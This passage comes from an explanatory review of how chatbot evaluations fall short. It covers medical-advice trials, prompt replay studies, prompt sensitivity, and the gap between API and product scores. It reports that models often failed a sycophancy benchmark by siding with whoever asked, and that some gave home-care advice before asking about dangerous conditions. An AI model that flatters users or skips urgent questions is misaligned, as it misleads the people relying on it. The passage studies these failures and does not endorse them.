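No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with models from 2026. The closest later trial compared DeepSeek, a Chinese model, with search engines. According to its record on Syfrah (2025), a website that tracks clinical trials, it enrolled 6,360 adults in mainland China, used 48 short medical cases and finished in July 2025. Participants first answered without help, so the researchers can measure how much each tool changed their answers. No results seem to have been published. The plan excludes anyone who finished in under six minutes in the chatbot group or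 under three minutes in the search group, which could favour the chatbot by removing more of its careless users.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to different versions of a chatbot. The versions that interviewed users gave more accurate diagnoses than one that let the user lead. This supports the idea that people also leave out important facts when they are really ill. But the study scored the chatbot's diagnoses, not the users' conclusions, and had no comparison group without AI.

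Two other studies looked at chatbot use around a doctor's appointment. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) compared doctors' prescriptions and clinical practice in about 5,800 outpatient visits by patients with access to a chatbot and a similar number by patients without it. In a *Lancet* study of 98 patients in Boston, summarised in Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, the chatbot's suggestions included the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases. Neither result shows whether patients would have made the right decision on their own after talking to the chatbot.

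Such evidence is also rare in the wider literature. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found 96 articles on chatbots as a source of health information for the public. Most evaluated the chatbots' replies or asked users for their opinions, and few observed what people did.

### Before the first message

The Oxford participants had an advantage over people who are really ill, because doctors had already identified the symptoms and described them in clear sentences. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* that medical evaluations usually begin after this work is done. In a first message, a patient may be vague, play down the problem or blame the wrong cause. Someone then has to turn that message into a description that a clinician could act on, and Hua and colleagues call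 the difference between the two the "preformulation gap".

In a clinic, the doctor closes this gap by taking a history. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. If questioning contributes that much, a benchmark that supplies the history in advance leaves out a large part of the task, and a high score can't show whether the chatbot would have obtained those facts itself.

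They illustrate the problem with a message they sent to ChatGPT in July 2026: "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning." The reply, from GPT-5.5 Instant, recommended small sips of fluid and bland food such as toast and rice, listed warning signs and ended with four questions, one of which asked about major medical conditions. If the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, the vomiting could be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A patient who stopped reading after the food advice would not see the question about medical conditions, which might have revealed this.

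To test how common such replies are, Hua and colleagues wrote four cases as a series of short, misspelled patient messages. Each began harmlessly and became more worrying:

- A 60-year-old man with stomach pain plans to drink alcohol and go to sleep.
- A 25-year-old has chest pain that is worse when breathing.
- A person who blames food poisoning for vomiting turns out to have diabetes.
- A person with a "pulled" calf muscle has just been on a long journey and takes hormonal contraception, both of which raise the risk of a blood clot.

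They sent the messages through APIs to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that approximate the ones in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each model went through each case twice, once with no other text and once with a short general instruction. The instruction was to ask the questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice, correct unsafe plans, recommend the right level of care, and write a summary that the patient could read to a clinician. It did not mention any of the four illnesses.

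| What the model did | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked three or more questions about urgency in its first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Corrected an unsafe plan once the patient had stated it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply to the vomiting patient | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
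| Wrote a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The instruction greatly changed the order in which the models gave advice and asked questions. Giving advice first is not always unsafe, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge, but it can confirm a patient's mistaken belief that the problem is minor. The models did this mostly when the patient's first message sounded harmless. When the message was "chest hurt", all three models listed emergency signs and asked questions even without the instruction. The summaries are weaker evidence, because the instruction asked for them and nobody independently rated how useful they were.

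The patient's fixed messages revealed the decisive facts on schedule, whether or not the model had asked. Hua and colleagues therefore repeated the vomiting and calf-pain cases with a simulated patient, played by another language model, who answered only what the model asked. The long journey came up in all six calf-pain conversations before the patient mentioned the unsafe plan. In the vomiting case, the diabetes came up by that point in only one of three conversations without the instruction to ask questions first, and in none of the three with it.

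Once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, all the models recognised the danger and recommended more urgent care. They had the medical knowledge, as the Oxford models did when given the full scenario, but they did not reliably get this information from the patient.

Four cases with one run each are too few to estimate how often chatbots fail in this way, and Hua and colleagues present the study as a demonstration. When the models were not given the instruction, they had no system prompt, so ChatGPT or Claude might behave differently in their apps. The researchers did not give the same messages to doctors or nurses, so it is unknown how often a clinician limited to a few text messages would have discovered the diabetes.

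## How much of a result comes from the prompt?

People in ChatBench and the Oxford trial often left out facts that the model needed, so their prompts explain part of the gap between model-only and joint scores. The size of that part is hard to measure because users tend to change how they write prompts as they learn what a better model can do. Researchers can separate the effects of the prompt and the model by saving the prompts that people wrote for one model and running them on another, a method known as replay.

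### Replaying old prompts on a new model

Let Q(m, p) be the average quality of the results when model m receives prompts p. The total gain from an upgrade is Q(new, new) − Q(old, old). Replay supplies a quantity that nobody observes in ordinary use, Q(new, old), which is the quality that the new model achieves with prompts written for the old one. It divides the gain into two parts:

Q(new, new) − Q(old, old) = [Q(new, old) − Q(old, old)] + [Q(new, new) − Q(new, old)].

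The first bracket is the model effect, where only the model changes, and the second is the prompting effect, where only the prompts change.

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that used this method. In total, 3,750 participants wrote nearly 37,000 prompts for image generators, which turn a written description into a picture. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote their prompts, and didn't tell them which they had. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the top fifth.

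In the first experiment, participants tried to copy a picture. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and measured how closely the images matched the target using CLIP, a neural network that places similar images close together. In the second experiment, participants designed a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family-owned brewery in Vermont. There was no target, so the researchers had a language model compare nearly 21 million pairs of logos and converted its choices into a quality score.

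In the copying task, people using DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than people using DALL-E 2. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 achieved 51% of this improvement when rerun on DALL-E 3, and the change in prompts accounted for about 48%. In the logo task, the change in model accounted for 93% of the gain and the change in prompts for only 7%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants using DALL-E 3 adapted to it in both tasks by writing prompts about a quarter longer, but this clearly improved results only in the copying task.

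Prompting's shares of the gain, half in copying and 7% in logo design, make the two tasks look more different than they were. Better prompts improved results by about 0.09 standard deviations in copying and 0.04 in logo design, while the new model improved them by about 0.10 and 0.53. Prompting's share was small in logo design mainly because the new model was so much better at logos. The estimate for copying is also imprecise. The reported p-value of 0.024 implies that prompting could have accounted for anything from about 6% to 90% of the gain.

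### The split depends on the order

Suppose a replay study with invented scores produces these four averages:

| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 60 | 63 |
| **New model** | 66 | 74 |

The upgrade raised the score by 14 points. If we count the model change first, the model adds 6 points (60 to 66) and the new prompts add 8 (66 to 74). If we count the prompt change first, the prompts add 3 points (60 to 63) and the model adds 11 (63 to 74). The results differ because the old model can't make full use of the new prompts, which add only 3 points on it but 8 on the new model.

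One solution is to average the two orders, which attributes 8.5 points to the new model and 5.5 to the new prompts. Another is to report the interaction separately. The new model alone adds 6 points and the new prompts alone add 3, while the interaction adds another 5 when both change.

Jahani and colleagues changed the model first, so their prompting effect includes the whole cross effect. This order suits a company that wants to know what it would lose if its users never adapted, because the model does change first in practice. It is less useful for deciding how much credit users deserve. The researchers also ran the new prompts on DALL-E 2, so readers can calculate the other splits from their results. On that model, the new prompts brought no clear benefit in either task.

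*Learning to Prompt* (Lin, 2025) reports the cross effect separately for Midjourney, another image generator. Lin took 1,000 prompts that people had written for version 3 and 1,000 for version 4, ran each set on both versions, and paired the prompts by similarity. GPT-4o described every image, and Lin measured how far each change moved the description from the old result towards the new one.

The table shows each part as a percentage of the total change. Except for the model effect, the percentages for the two DALL-E tasks come from subtracting the published averages.

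| | New model alone | New prompts alone | Cross effect | Prompting, averaged over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 43 | 21 | 36 | 39 |
| Image copying (Jahani and colleagues) | 51 | 12 | 37 | 30 |
| Logo design (Jahani and colleagues) | 93 | −2 | 9 | 3 |
| Midjourney (Lin) | 20 | 73 | 7 | 77 |

In the copying task, prompting accounts for about half the gain only when the model changes first. Averaged over both orders, its share is about 30%.

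Lin's 73% measures how much the content of the images changed, not whether they got better, so it can't be compared with the other figures. Lin's users also chose their own subjects. If one person asked version 3 for a robot in a city and another asked version 4 for a robot in a forest, the difference would be attributed to the prompts even if neither person had adapted to the model. Pairing similar prompts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

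The study gives better evidence about how people adapt. After the upgrade to version 4, the same users wrote "realistic" and "detailed" less often, because the model now produced such images by default. They used more words for colours and photographic effects, which it handled better.

### Does a better model call for more effort?

Jahani and colleagues also describe prompting with an illustrative formula, in which quality is 1 − e^(−θsx). Here θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort the user puts into prompts. If each unit of effort costs k, the best amount of effort is

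x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs).

The preprint says that the best amount of effort "also rises" with the model's capacity. That is true only when θs is less than about 2.7 times k, meaning that effort is a heavy burden on the user. But the preprint assumes that prompting is almost no burden, and in that case the best amount of effort falls as capacity rises. With s = 1 and k = 0.01, doubling θ from 0.5 to 1 reduces it from about 7.8 to 4.6, because a better model gets close to perfect quality with less work. The formula then predicts a negative prompting effect, the opposite of what the copying experiment found.

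The journal version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (*Information Systems Research*, 2026) says that effort "may change". Effort does rise under an alternative formula with no upper limit on quality. The replay results depend on neither formula because they come directly from running the prompts.

### Automatic prompt rewriting

If better prompts improve results, a product could try to write them for its users. DALL-E 3 normally passes each prompt to GPT-4, which usually adds detail before the image model receives it. Jahani and colleagues left this feature on for their third group and tried to turn it off for the other DALL-E 3 users, although some rewriting still occurred.

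Rewriting users' prompts removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 in the copying task, with a margin of error from 40% to 76%. The rewritten prompts often contained details that were not in the target picture, and users couldn't correct for changes they didn't know about. In the logo task, rewriting raised scores by 3.2%, but the true effect could range from a fall of 5.6% to a rise of 12.1%. Extra detail seems to do less harm when many results would be acceptable.

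Rewriting can cause similar problems in text. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put typing errors into test questions and had a small Llama model correct the text before answering. On mathematics problems with mistyped letters, the correction step recovered half of the lost accuracy. But on yes-or-no questions about a passage, accuracy fell from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on.

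A rewriter also can't supply a fact that only the user knows. It could turn "what can i take for a headache" into a well-organised request for advice on painkillers, but the chatbot would still have to ask the user to find out that they take warfarin.

### What may not carry over to chat

The replay studies used image generators, which differ from chatbots in several ways. Each prompt in the experiments by Jahani and colleagues stood alone, and the participants knew that the model would not store earlier ones. In a chat, the user's second message often responds to something in the first reply. If the new model's reply includes the question "Do you take any other medicines?" and the old model's reply did not, the old conversation contains no answer to replay. Researchers can replay a first message, but for the rest of the conversation they need either new participants or a simulated user.

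Even with image generators, people rely heavily on the images they have just seen when they write the next prompt. Lin simulated Midjourney users who had to choose and order their prompts in advance and could not reorder them after seeing the images. The simulated users needed 313% more prompts to reach the real users' final prompt.

People copying a picture can also see everything they need to describe. They may describe it badly, but they can compare each attempt with the target. A patient asking about a symptom has no target to compare the answer with. Practice with a new model might teach patients to write longer messages without teaching them which facts to mention.

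Finally, the experiments scored the images, not the decisions people made with them. Each study also examined only one upgrade, between models that are now several years old. The method applies to chatbots better than the percentages do. It also shows that benchmarks that reuse the same questions for every new model measure the model effect but miss anything users gain by changing how they ask.

### Does the exact wording still matter?

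In a replay study, the old and new prompts can differ in both wording and content. Other studies change only the wording. Researchers call a model prompt-sensitive if its results change when a prompt's wording or layout changes but its meaning does not.

In a 2024 paper, Sclar and colleagues showed that changing capital letters, spaces or separators in a prompt could significantly alter a model's score. Mizrahi and colleagues found that different versions of the same instruction could produce large differences in accuracy and change the ranking of models. In response, some researchers began to test each model with many prompts and report the spread of its scores or its worst result instead of a single number.

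Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the version. The scoring program had compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer options instead of checking written replies. When the model wrote an answer and a second language model judged whether it was correct, the standard deviation across versions fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. The rankings of the four open models also became much more consistent, and their average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

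Using a model as the judge may be a weakness, because its verdicts can also depend on wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 such judges with two wordings of the same instruction and found that rewording reduced their agreement on all four tasks, by a practically important amount on two. But Hua, Tang and colleagues checked their judge's verdicts against people's and found that they matched closely.

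The same human check shows that a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. All 12 versions gave the same result, right or wrong, on 73% of the questions, and at least one differed on the other 27%. If about as many answers improve as get worse, the benchmark score stays about the same, but a user may still get a wrong answer because of how they phrased the question.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measure these changes by dividing the variance in right and wrong answers into two parts:

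Var(Y) = V(item) + V(prompt).

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. V(item) is the variation between questions that are consistently easy or hard, and V(prompt) is the variation between versions of the same question. Suppose two models both score 80%. One answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly in every version, so all of its variance is V(item). The other answers each question correctly in 80% of its versions, so all of its variance is V(prompt). You can't tell these models apart using a benchmark with only one version of each question.

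For the two commercial models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, V(prompt) was more than a quarter of the total. This is an upper limit on the effect of wording, because the researchers ran each version only once, and some answers might have changed if they had run the same text again.

These models lost more accuracy from some kinds of change than from others. The table shows the average loss in percentage points across six multiple-choice benchmarks for the most harmful change of each kind.

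| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, spacing and similar changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Extra context, such as a persona or emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Extra symbols or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so these losses may not apply to its stronger settings. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 scored almost the same on 1,037 questions from law-school admission tests whether they received no extra instructions, an expert persona or a required answer format. The results are compatible, because the law-school study changed only the instructions, while Romanou and colleagues also changed the questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 4.9 points on one set of problems and 0.9 points on another.

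Small losses can still affect comparisons between models. Romanou and colleagues tested six open models and found that a single kind of change altered their ranking in 63% of cases. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compares how much 29 models benefit from being told to reason step by step. Rewording the baseline request for a plain answer reversed the order of about 13% of model pairs on one mathematics benchmark and 9% on another.

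These studies suggest that the very large swings in early work came mostly from scoring, and that strong models now handle different instructions well. They are still somewhat sensitive to how the question itself is written. The evidence doesn't cover the GPT-6 generation, so the current size of the effect is unknown.

There is also a mathematical reason why some sensitivity is to be expected. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the log probability of the model's next word as a function f of the prompt's numerical representation x. For a reworded prompt x′ that is close to x, the change is approximately the gradient of f multiplied by the difference between the two prompts, so its size is at most about

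‖∇f(x)‖ · ‖x′ − x‖.

Two prompts that mean the same to a reader can still have different representations in the model. Training can make the difference small, but nothing in the model forces it to be zero.

### Rewording and missing information

Some changes to a prompt's wording destroy information, though many tests of wording assume that the meaning stays intact. Zhu and colleagues put one typing error into 10% of the words in each question. GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 91% to 82% with reasoning turned off, and from 91% to 76% with reasoning set to high. These averages come from only 100 questions per benchmark. A program made the errors, so real users' typos might do less damage.

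The researchers examined which errors mattered in smaller models. On mathematics problems that the models had solved in their original form, swapping neighbouring characters led to a wrong answer 77% of the time if the swap changed a number, and 33% of the time if it didn't. In another test, errors in the relevant part of a problem lowered accuracy by 21 points, while errors in an irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Adding filler such as "um" and "you know" had almost no effect. If a typo turns 48 apples into 84, the model may solve the new problem correctly and still be marked wrong. It can't recover the original number from the text, so the failure is due to lost information rather than sensitivity to wording.

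Prompts can also lack information the model needs. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compares minimal prompts with prompts that explain the task. A minimal prompt might contain a film review followed by the word "Sentiment:", without specifying whether the answer should be "positive", a score out of ten or a sentence. Models did better with full instructions, and their results varied less. Part of the apparent sensitivity therefore came from prompts that didn't specify the task. Adding a few worked examples removed most of that problem.

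The meaning of a prompt can have a consistent effect even when the wording changes the size of that effect. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), a study of models that write and run software, asking for several approaches made every tested model reason more under all four phrasings of the request. The average increase ranged from 3 times for a short phrasing to 6.7 times for a long one. Adding unrelated text of the same length made almost no difference.

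Evaluators can distinguish sensitivity to wording from missing information by asking whether an expert who saw only the prompt could give an acceptable answer. If the expert could, and the model answers correctly in one wording but not in another, the model is sensitive to wording. If the expert couldn't, the prompt lacks information, and the model can only ask for it, give advice that covers the possibilities or guess. For example, "what can i take for a headache" and "Which painkiller should I use for my headache?" differ in wording, while adding "I take warfarin" provides information that affects which painkillers are safe.

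Paraphrasing a benchmark question does little to imitate a real user, because every version still contains all the facts. It typically lowered the strong models' scores in these studies by 0 to 6 points. In the Oxford trial, scores fell much further, by about 26 points, between the full scenarios and the users' conversations. Missing facts may not explain all of that drop, but the comparison suggests that leaving out facts affects scores more than wording does.

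Replay could measure the prompt's effect directly. Researchers could take the first messages that people sent, add only the missing facts, and run both versions on the same model. The difference in accuracy would show how much the omissions reduce it. A third version, with the same facts as the second but better prose, would show how much wording adds. Whether a poor prompt should count against the chatbot depends on what the evaluator wants the reliability figure to describe.

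## How much does the product interface change the result?

Most of the studies described so far used the model through an API or a plain chat page made for the experiment, without the hidden instructions and settings that a consumer product adds. Researchers can measure the combined effect of these additions by sending the same prompt to the product and to the API.

### The same questions sent two ways

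Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues compared chatbot web pages with APIs for seven systems: two versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking), three of Claude (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two of Gemini 3 Flash (Fast and Thinking). They used nine benchmarks. Six are well-known tests of knowledge and reasoning, from which they selected 858 informative questions. The other three cover social stereotypes, expert knowledge and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whoever is asking). Software typed each question into the product's web page and sent the same text to the closest matching API, five times each.

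The researchers tried to rule out differences between the two sets of answers that had little to do with the product's design. To reduce differences in which model answered, they used the same subscription for all accounts with a given product and sent all requests from one network. They turned off memory and tools such as web search. They couldn't turn off search in Gemini, so they told it not to search, in both the product and the API. To keep a model update from affecting only one side, the software submitted each question to all the products and APIs within seconds. The same program then marked all the answers.

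On average, the APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the products, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems scored lower in the product, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. With the benchmarks weighted equally, the share of wrong answers rose from about 12% in the APIs to 15% in the products. Repeat consistency was also lower in the products, at 94.8% versus 96.9%.

The table shows the average scores in per cent, the gap between the best and worst systems when tested through the API, and how well the API ranking of the seven systems matched their ranking in the products.

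| Benchmark | API | Chat product | Best minus worst API score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 98.7 | 97.0 | 1.2 | 0.07 |
| ARC (school science) | 99.0 | 98.6 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 94.7 | 93.2 | 3.4 | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 92.0 | 89.1 | 8.3 | 0.96 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 93.3 | 91.1 | 8.4 | 0.46 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 94.4 | 93.5 | 9.5 | 0.75 |
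| WinoGrande (filling a gap in a sentence) | 93.8 | 88.5 | 10.0 | 0.50 |
| AITA (avoiding sycophancy) | 79.1 | 67.2 | 19.0 | 0.50 |
| AA-Omniscience (expert knowledge) | 49.9 | 46.0 | 49.1 | 0.96 |

These averages hide large differences between systems. The gap was statistically significant in 42 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark. The API scored higher in 40 of these, and the product scored higher in the other two, both with GPT-5.3 Instant. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% on WinoGrande through the API but only 75% in ChatGPT.

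The sycophancy test had the largest average gap between the API and the app. It presents a personal dispute twice. The person asking is in the right the first time and in the wrong the second, and a model fails if it sides with that person both times. Claude Haiku passed 73% of these pairs through the API and 44% in the Claude app. Without this test, the average gap across benchmarks would be about 2.4 points instead of 3.4.

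### Why the rankings changed

The average rank correlation across the nine benchmarks was 0.52, where 1 would mean the systems ranked in the same order in both settings. Two systems from the same company sometimes swapped places. For example, Claude Sonnet beat Claude Haiku on WinoGrande by 5 points through the API but finished slightly behind it in the app.

Rankings changed most where the API scores were close together. On the 237 mathematics questions, only about three correct answers separated the best API score from the worst. The systems scored 0.1 to 5 points lower in the products, which was enough to reorder them. On the expert-knowledge test, drops of 2 to 10 points changed the ranking little because the API scores ranged from 14% to 63%.

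When API scores are far apart, the ranking is likely to hold in the product only if the systems' scores fall by similar amounts. On the sycophancy test, the API scores were up to 19 points apart, but the change from API to product ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 28, and the correlation between API and product results was only 0.50. The low correlations for mathematics and academic subjects are weaker evidence of a product effect, because the scores were so close that two batches of runs through the same API might also produce different rankings. Either way, a lead of one or two points on such a benchmark gives a buyer little reason to choose one chatbot over another.

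### Can API settings reproduce the product?

If the products' hidden instructions caused the gap, evaluators could close it by adding the same instructions to their API requests. Wang and colleagues tried this for five systems, using publicly circulated versions of the instructions, which may be incomplete or out of date. Repeat consistency through the API fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the products' 94.8%. On average, the instructions account for about three-quarters of the consistency gap.

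Adding the instructions to the API did not reproduce the products' accuracy. The published scores for the five systems imply that the average gap shrank from 3.4 points to 0.5, but mostly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 88% on HellaSwag through the API and 91% in ChatGPT, but the instructions lowered its API score to 63%. On the sycophancy test, they raised Claude Opus's API score from 79% to 88%, further from the 68% it scored in the app.

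The average size of the gaps, ignoring their direction, barely changed. Wang and colleagues report 6.5 points without the instructions and 6.4 with them. The scores they list for each system and benchmark give smaller averages, about 3.8 and 4.2, but support the same conclusion.

The researchers also varied randomness and reasoning effort on four models. Randomness made no significant difference to accuracy, and reasoning effort made a significant difference in only one of eight comparisons. However, they tested these settings only on BBQ and HellaSwag, where the average gaps were about 2 points and 1 point. On WinoGrande, GPT-5.4 scored 85% through the API with reasoning off, 9 points less than with it on. If ChatGPT used less reasoning than the API, that might explain up to about half of the 19-point gap on that benchmark.

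### How far to trust the 3.4 points

The researchers matched products to APIs by name and public documentation, but could not confirm that each pair ran the same model version. Some of the gap may therefore come from different models rather than from the layers around them. This distinction matters less to users, who get whichever model the product runs.

The benchmarks may also exaggerate how consistently the products do worse, because average API scores were above 90% on seven of the nine. When a model gets 99% of the answers right, almost any change in its behaviour will lower the score. On harder tasks, the same change might correct as many answers as it makes wrong. But this can't be the whole explanation, because all seven systems also did worse in the product on the expert-knowledge test, where most had plenty of room to improve.

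Wang and colleagues also conclude that moving from the API to the product can hurt performance as much as going back a full model version, but their comparison is misleading. Averaged over the nine benchmarks, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 5.0 points lower in ChatGPT than through the API. The API scores of GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 without reasoning differed by an average of 4.5 points, ignoring direction. But the newer model did worse on eight of the nine benchmarks and averaged 1.3 points lower, so going back a version would have slightly improved the average score.

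For comparison, ChatBench's free-text scores differed by an average of 10 points from the results of people using the same models. The studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the product's hidden layers matter less than the user does. The audit also left out much of what makes a product different, because it was run with search and memory turned off and used exam questions instead of ordinary messages.

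### What search changes

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (August 2026), Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues tested ChatGPT and the matching API, each with web search on and off. They used GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people who used ChatGPT without logging in. They sent 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, three times in each of the four conditions.

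| | Correct: API | Correct: ChatGPT | Inconsistent: API | Inconsistent: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% | 19.2% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% | 6.4% | 12.3% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% | 12.8% | 8.4% |

A question counts as inconsistent if the three runs did not all choose the same option. With search off, ChatGPT was 2 to 3 points less accurate than the API, a gap similar to the one in the larger audit. Search lowered accuracy in every case, but on SafetyBench it lowered the API's accuracy so much that ChatGPT scored higher. An evaluator who tested only the API with search on would have underestimated ChatGPT's accuracy on that benchmark.

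These results don't show that search generally makes chatbots less accurate. A typical BBQ question describes two people and asks which of them was uncomfortable using a phone. The correct answer is either in the description or can't be determined, so a web page can't improve the model's answer but can make it worse. Search is more useful for questions about recent events or obscure facts, which neither benchmark was designed to test.

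Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Instant did 2.5 points better on BBQ in ChatGPT than through the API, whereas Encarnación and colleagues found that it did 2.8 points worse, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The first team used paid accounts and the second stayed logged out, and they drew different samples of questions. A gap measured with one kind of account may therefore not apply to another.

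Accuracy scores also don't capture differences in what users read. On SafetyBench with search off, 39% of the API's replies consisted only of the chosen option, while nearly all of ChatGPT's included an explanation. With search on, the API and ChatGPT had only 4% of their cited web pages in common. The product may not explain all of this difference, since two batches of searches through the same route might also cite different pages. The researchers did not systematically judge whether either set of sources was better, but finding out which sources ChatGPT shows its users requires testing ChatGPT itself.

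### A chatbot that asks for missing facts

So far, the differences between products and APIs have been side effects of how companies build their products. A company can also design the interface to improve results, for instance by having the chatbot ask for information that users leave out. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) built such a chatbot at Google, named Wayfinding AI, and describe it in *Towards Better Health Conversations*.

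Three rounds of interviews with 33 people shaped the chatbot's design. In the first, eight out of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before it answered. In the second, the chatbot gave long answers with questions in the middle or at the end, and only one out of ten participants answered the questions directly. Some had not noticed them, and one took them for "rhetorical questions". For the final version, the researchers put the questions in the main column and the best answer so far in a separate column beside it.

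In a later study, 130 people each discussed a health question of their own with both Wayfinding AI and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. Wayfinding AI asked a specific question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary chatbot. Users often answered these questions, and conversations about symptoms lasted about five turns with Wayfinding AI, compared with about three with the ordinary chatbot.

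When participants compared the two chatbots directly, they preferred Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, and how well it fitted their situation and understood their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or help in reaching their goal, and were neutral about which chatbot they would choose next time. The result is therefore mixed, even as evidence of preference.

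The study does not show whether users reached better conclusions. Nobody checked the answers against a diagnosis, and the researchers told participants not to act on what they read. Good ratings can't show this either, since users' opinions predicted their results poorly in the Oxford trial. The layout and the model's behaviour also changed together, so the study can't separate their effects.

Asking users questions should probably still help, because users in the Oxford trial left out information and the SymptomAI versions that interviewed users gave better diagnoses. But a more accurate reply improves the joint score only if users use it at least as well as before.

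### When questions make people less careful

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment on what people do with a chatbot's answer after it has asked them questions. The 180 participants each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the other half got an answer straight away. Two of the three answers broke a requirement visible on the screen. In one, the user needed a lock installed within a week, but the chatbot recommended one that would take two weeks to arrive.

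People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They spent less time reading the answer (55 seconds on average instead of 81) and were more likely to accept it without changes, whether it was correct (76% compared with 61%) or flawed (52% compared with 39%). The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and flawed answers was about the same, at 24 points with questions and 22 without. The questions therefore made people more willing to accept any answer, without making them noticeably better at telling correct answers from flawed ones.

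Mistakes were especially easy to miss when they concerned something the chatbot had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of the answers with such a mistake, compared with 43% when the mistake concerned something it had not asked about. In the second case, the chatbot might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock themselves and follow that preference, but miss the deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering questions can make people feel understood, which makes checking seem less necessary.

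The experiment leaves out the main benefit of asking questions, which is that a real chatbot would use the extra information to avoid some mistakes. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance and put the same number of mistakes in both groups. The acceptance rates suggest that if 20 out of 100 answers are flawed when the chatbot asks nothing, users would accept about eight of the flawed ones. If the chatbot asks questions, they would accept the same number when only 15 are flawed. Questions would therefore have to prevent about a quarter of the flawed answers to keep users from accepting more of them, assuming that people behave the same way when mistakes are rarer.

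A question that reveals a patient is taking warfarin could easily pass this threshold, because the chatbot's advice might be dangerous without that information, but a question about a minor preference might not.

### Showing confidence and sources

Designers could try to make people more careful by showing how confident the model is. In Warren, Eser and colleagues' *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 5,151 US adults each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some of the answers were wrong, including one that gave five times the correct starting dose of a blood-pressure drug. The researchers added different indicators to the screenshots, such as a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage or icons for sources.

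Participants could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones, rating their accuracy at an average of 3.77 and 3.62 out of 5, respectively. Signs of high or low confidence had an equally small effect, also with averages of 3.77 and 3.62, and changed the ratings of correct and incorrect answers by similar amounts. The researchers assigned confidence levels regardless of whether the answer was correct. Accurate indicators would move ratings in the right direction, but these results suggest that the effect would be small.

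Users may also misunderstand what confidence means. In interviews with Warren and colleagues, some people said confidence was the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it showed how much of the answer came from the source. One participant assumed that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

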